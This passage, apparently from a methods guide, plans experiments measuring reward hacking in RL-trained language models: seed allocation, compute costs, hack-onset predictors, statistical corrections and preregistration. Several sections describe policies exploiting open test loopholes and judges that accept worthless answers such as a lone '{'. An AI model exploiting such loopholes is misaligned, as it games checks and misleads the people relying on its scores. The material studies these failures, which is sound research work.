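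Beigi and colleagues also ran three branches, each with a different one of the three loopholes in their tests left open and the other two closed. Within 60 steps, 85% to 91% of the hacks in each branch used the open loophole. Any explanation other than the reward would have to account for why the hacks shifted to whichever loophole was still rewarded.

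## Planning a full experiment on a fixed budget

Comparing several errors at several intensities can easily take a hundred training runs, so a team should decide what each run is for before starting. Suppose the team wants to know which of four bonuses lowers the clean score most, and whether the answer depends on the size of the bonus. The bonuses reward a certain word, a reassuring closing phrase, a three-part layout and self-praise. Wang and colleagues compared the same four kinds of bias with one run each, but in this example the starting model produces the triggers at similar rates.

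| Arms | Number of arms | Seeds per arm | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (four types at three intensities) | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Shuffled bonus (one for each type) | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 17 | – | 97 |

The main outcome is the clean score, averaged over a fixed window late in training. Each shuffled arm uses the strongest bonus of its type, to test whether noise alone would cause the damage. The biased and shuffled arms use seeds 1 to 5, and the clean arm uses seeds 1 to 17. A short pilot sets the intensities first, and its runs are in addition to the 97 in the main experiment.

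To learn about types of error and not just four particular triggers, the team could use a different trigger of each type with each seed, which would require no extra runs. Five triggers per type is still a small sample if they differ as much as "Certainly" and "python" did.

### Why the clean arm gets 17 seeds

All 12 biased arms share one control, so if the clean runs happen to score too high, every error looks harmful. With n seeds in each biased arm and m in the clean arm, the variance of each difference is

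σ²/n + σ²/m

One more clean run lowers this by about σ²/m². One more seed in every biased arm lowers it by about σ²/n² but costs 12 runs, a gain of σ²/(12n²) per run. The best allocation makes the two gains equal, which gives

m = n·√12

With n = 5 runs in each of the 12 other arms, the best size for the control arm is 17.3 runs, which rounds to 17 and brings the total to 77. The standard error of each comparison is then 0.51σ, against 0.58σ if the team divided the same 77 runs equally among the 13 arms. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare several doses of a drug with one control, and *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (2018) derives the best share for the control group.

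The rule assumes that all arms vary equally. A clean arm may vary less because its policies have no planted exploit to find. If its standard deviation is half that of the biased arms, it needs only about 9 seeds.

The rule also assumes that runs with the same seed are no more alike than other runs. If so, the 12 extra clean runs lower the standard error by 20%. That reduction shrinks to 9% if scores from shared seeds have a correlation of 0.5, and to 2% if the correlation is 0.9. Policies trained with the same seed soon diverge in reinforcement learning, so the extra runs are probably worthwhile, but the team could estimate the correlation from the first five seeds before running them.

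The extra clean runs don't help compare one error type with another, since that comparison doesn't involve the clean arm. A team that only wants to rank the error types would do better to use those runs for more seeds in the biased arms.

### What it costs

A run in the overwritten-tests experiment took about three hours on four H200 processors, or 12 GPU-hours, so 97 such runs would take about 1,160 GPU-hours. At the 64 H100-hours per run that Plesner and colleagues report, the total would be about 6,200. Their runs took more GPU time partly because they used a model twice as large and allowed answers more than twice as long. In both experiments a program checked the answers, but the worked design needs language-model judges, which would add to either total.

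Experiments can use much less compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, ran 1,668 training runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters in 1,468 GPU-hours. At that rate, 97 runs would take about 85 GPU-hours, though most of their runs used short answers and small batches.

The compute time per run can also differ between arms. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against judges that accept certain worthless answers, such as a single "{". A run took about 2.7 hours if the policy learned to give such answers, because they were short, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise.

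### Cutting the budget to a third

A third of the budget covers about 32 full runs. The table still follows the √k rule, giving the clean arm √k times as many runs as each of the k biased arms.

| Change to the design | Runs | Share of full cost | Claim given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffled arms | 77 | 79% | That the harm is more than the effect of added noise |
| Two intensities | 74 | 76% | Where between weak and strong the damage begins |
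| Two types | 52 | 54% | Anything about the other two types |
| Two types, two intensities, four seeds | 32 | 33% | Both of the previous two, and smaller effects |
| One type | 29 | 30% | Which type does more harm |
| A model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of 4 billion | 97 | 27% | Anything about the larger model |

Dropping an intensity saves few runs, because the shuffled arms remain and the clean arm needs almost as many runs as before. Keeping only one error type meets the budget but rules out comparing error types. The 32-run version can still compare two types, though the standard errors for comparing each arm with the clean arm are about 20% larger.

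The last row uses the compute figures from *SimHack*, where a run took about 13 A100-hours with the smaller model and 49 with the larger. Switching to the smaller model keeps every comparison, but a small model may barely learn to exploit the error, as happened with the smallest one in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. The team should choose this cut only if the small model exploits at least the strongest bonuses in the pilot.

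Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, made cuts of this kind in a study of whether a language model can train several times on the same batch of text. The original plan needed about 1,725 GPU-hours. Using a smaller model, a quarter of the training data, fewer learning rates and one fewer arm reduced the estimate to 73, but Fischetti acknowledges that the results don't apply to larger scales. The estimate also assumed three seeds. The study ended up with eight and some extra experiments, and used 279 hours on its slowest type of processor alone.

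### Many cells or many seeds

A cell is one combination of error type and intensity. A team can run many cells once each to map where damage occurs, or run a few cells many times to test whether the damage is real.

Mapping is better at finding thresholds. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, testing only three flip rates below 30% would have missed most of the damage from whole-group flips. Mapping can also show a trend. If the clean score falls steadily over six intensities, that is evidence of an effect even though each point is a single run.

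Single runs mislead readers who pick out individual cells. Suppose a team runs each of 24 cells once, none of the errors has any effect, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. The worst cell will still score about 10 points below the average by chance. Plesner and colleagues sensibly label their single-seed sweep of 25 cells as exploratory.

A two-stage plan combines the two approaches. With the same 97 runs, the team could first train six intensities of each error type with one seed (24 runs), plus 5 clean runs. It would then choose one intensity per type by a rule written in advance, such as the lowest one at which the clean score fell by 5 points. The second stage would use new seeds, with 8 for each chosen cell (32 runs), 5 for each shuffled arm (20) and 16 for the clean arm. The standard error of each comparison with the clean arm falls from 0.51σ to 0.43σ,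 and the team has 4 such comparisons to correct for instead of 12. But it can no longer test how the ranking changes with intensity.

The final estimates should leave out the first-stage runs, because luck in those runs' scores influenced which cells the team chose. Singh and colleagues found a gain on one model with six seeds, but it did not appear with eighteen new ones. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones move, reports a large gap in ten exploratory seeds. An audit found that the arms were not comparable. The researchers corrected the design, froze it before running seeds 100 to 119, and excluded the exploratory results from their inference.

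*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for such staged plans. Pilot results may change the later stages, but only through rules the researchers have already written down. One of the paper's example rules is to switch to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

### Choosing cells by prediction

Predictions may rule out some cells before the team pays for any full runs. SimHack is a simulator of how often a policy hacks during training. For every prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of rollouts from these probabilities and updates them roughly as

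new probabilities ∝ a·(old probabilities) + b

where a strengthens or weakens existing habits and b adds new ones. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, so a hack on one prompt can make hacks on other prompts more likely. The researchers fitted these effects to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then simulated 100 runs for each of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, using only its behaviour before training.

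They had also trained the larger model ten times on each recipe and used five of those runs at a time to check predictions of the median onset.

| Prediction based on | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| The other five real runs | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The ten small runs take about 133 A100-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The second row shows that a median onset from five seeds can easily be a quarter too early or too late, which is a concern for the worked design.

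SimHack's tests varied the model size, prompt order, number of rollouts and learning rate, but kept the same reward and pool of prompts. The simulator could therefore help a team choose a run length that leaves time for hacking to appear, but its accuracy for new error types or intensities is unknown. It might extend to other bonus sizes, because it calculates advantages from the rewards, but the team would need to check this against real runs.

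Lyu and colleagues use a simpler predictor called exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

exposure = rollouts per step × share containing the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

One study fine-tuned starting models to produce 14 known exploits at three different rates, and rotated the rates across three seeds so that each exploit was assigned every rate. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Before ten further runs, the study also recorded predictions of which exploit would take hold first, and nine were correct.

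In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. With 256 rollouts per step and a perfect trigger detector, a trigger that appears in 1% of responses has an exposure of 2.6. A trigger that appears in 0.1% has an exposure of only 0.26, so it would be a poor choice of cell. This cutoff comes from one small model on mathematics problems and may not apply to a bonus added to a graded score. Measuring exposure took 4,000 sampled responses per set of problems, about 5% of the number sampled in one training run.

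The rotation fits 42 combinations of exploit and rate into three runs, so mapping them takes very little compute. But the exploits compete, and once one dominates, the policy hardly produces the others. The design can show which exploit the policy finds first, but not how much harm each would do alone.

### Analysing the 97 runs

For the 60 biased runs, a suitable model is

score = μ + type + intensity + (type × intensity) + seed + error

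where μ is the overall mean and the last term is the variation that the others don't explain. The interaction, type × intensity, measures whether the difference between types changes as the bonus grows. If self-praise costs 2 points more than the layout at the weakest bonus and 10 points more at the strongest, one average difference would hide this.

The clean arm does not fit into this grid because it has no error type. The team can instead fit a mean for each of the 17 arms, along with seed effects, and calculate every comparison from those means. The seed effects should be random, that is, treated as draws from one distribution. If each seed gets its own free parameter, the parameters for seeds 6 to 17 will fit the 12 extra clean runs exactly, and those runs will contribute nothing to the comparison.

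With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds and no benefit from sharing them, the standard errors are:

- 1.8 points for the difference between two types, averaged over intensities
- 2.5 points for the difference between one biased arm and the clean arm
- 4.5 points for the change in a type difference from one intensity to another

The design therefore ranks the types fairly well but would miss all but the largest interactions.

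Testing 12 arms against one control also produces false alarms. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

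The correction can change a paper's conclusions. Plesner and colleagues compared the best scores at eight flip rates with one clean arm and stated that their p-values were uncorrected. The four smallest were 0.0018 (50% flips), 0.0037 (40%), 0.023 (30%) and 0.028 (25%). Under Holm's method, the first two are below their thresholds of 0.0063 and 0.0071. The third is above its threshold of 0.0083, so only the losses at 40% and 50% remain significant.

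Dunnett's test is an alternative designed for comparing several treatments with one control. It uses the correlation between comparisons that share a control (*Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs*, 2021). This correlation is n/(n + m), which is 0.5 with equal arms but only 0.23 with 5 seeds per treatment and 17 for the control, so the test has less advantage here. It also assumes normally distributed scores. Holm's method works with any valid test, so it is safer when some runs learn to hack and others don't.

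The large clean arm is especially useful for comparing counts of hacked runs. With five seeds in each arm, Fisher's exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.008, so no arm could pass the first Holm threshold. If the clean arm has 17 runs and none are hacked, four hacked runs out of five in another arm give p = 0.0007.

The clean runs can also show how large a difference chance alone can produce. Fischetti included an extra arm that should have behaved exactly like the baseline, and used its spread as a noise floor. In the worked design, the team can pick 5 of the 17 clean runs, treat them as a biased arm and compare them with the other 12. There are 6,188 ways to choose the 5 runs. If many of these comparisons give a loss as large as a real arm's, that arm's loss is weak evidence that the bias had an effect.

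### Crashed runs

The team should decide before training how to treat runs that stop early. After a hardware fault, the team can resume the run from its last checkpoint or repeat it with the same seed. Fischetti's software saved the state of the optimiser, the data order and the random number generator, and Fischetti checked that resumed runs matched uninterrupted ones.

A crash that the policy caused is part of the result. Suppose the clean arm averages 0.60 and the five runs of a biased arm score 0.60, 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.10. The last run crashed because the policy wrote endless answers until memory ran out. The biased arm loses about 10 points if that run is included, but only half a point if it is dropped. The main analysis could carry the run's last clean score forward to the end of training, and a second analysis could give the run the lowest score in the experiment, to see whether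 the conclusion changes.

Rules about outcomes should cover every way a run can end. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments with three possible outcomes defined in advance, but three of the five runs in one arm fit none of them.

If the team changes its software partway through, restarting every arm avoids a new confound. The drone researchers restarted even though their change only made the program faster and they had not yet looked at any results.

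### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before the results exist. It is common in medicine and psychology, but *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of language models that classify conflicts between Chinese laws, notes that it is still uncommon in language research. The researchers publicly registered their decision rule and a total of 18 runs, had a program generate the seeds, and promised not to add more.

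Singh and colleagues fixed the hypotheses, the primary comparisons, the groups of tests to correct together and the equivalence margins for each study. They labeled every result as primary, secondary or exploratory. They kept the plans in their own files, which gives readers less assurance than a public registry would.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), which studies ways to suppress reward hacking under GRPO, is the closest example to the worked design. Before 16 training runs, the researchers predicted whether hacking would end below 2% or at 10% or more, and 13 predictions held. One run ended at 2.19%, and they reported that it fell short. Without the written threshold, they could easily have called it a success.

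Plans can also go wrong, as when one of Fischetti's registered rules would have excluded every condition in the final stage. The rule excluded any condition whose best learning rate was the highest or lowest tried, and only two rates remained by then. Fischetti applied the rule to the earlier, wider search instead, and recorded that decision before analysing the runs it affected. Running the planned analysis on invented data would probably have revealed the problem earlier. Fischetti also looked at the results twice before all the runs had finished, and disclosed both looks.

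Researchers can preregister a test and still change how they interpret its result. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) is a preregistered study with 32 pretraining runs. After seeing the result, the researchers kept the planned comparison and test but changed their account of what the conditions represented. The paper reports this change, so readers can judge the new account separately.

For the worked design, the plan should fix the late window, the 12 comparisons with the clean arm, the 6 comparisons between types, the seeds, the correction and the rules for crashes. The pilot can still set the intensities if the plan specifies how.

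### What a paper must report

Singh and colleagues show why the training budget belongs on this list. In their test, a reward that scores the intermediate steps of a solution was 1.5 points ahead of standard GRPO after equal numbers of updates, but 14.3 points behind after equal numbers of generated tokens. Records of the code matter as well, since Plesner and colleagues' archives no longer show exactly which version was used for each run.

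For others to repeat a comparison of reward errors, they need:

- the reward code, including the trigger detector, its measured error rates and the size of each bonus
- the exact starting checkpoint and how often it produces each trigger
- the prompts, template, sampling settings, group size, length cap and KL weight, and whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation
- how the team tuned the settings, and for which arms
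- the judge or checker behind the clean score, with its version
- training steps, generated tokens and GPU-hours for each arm, with the type of processor
- every seed, what it controls, and the number of runs that the team planned, started, lost and excluded
- the training reward, clean score and trigger rate of each run over time, as data files
- the code version for each run
- the dated plan, with every departure from it
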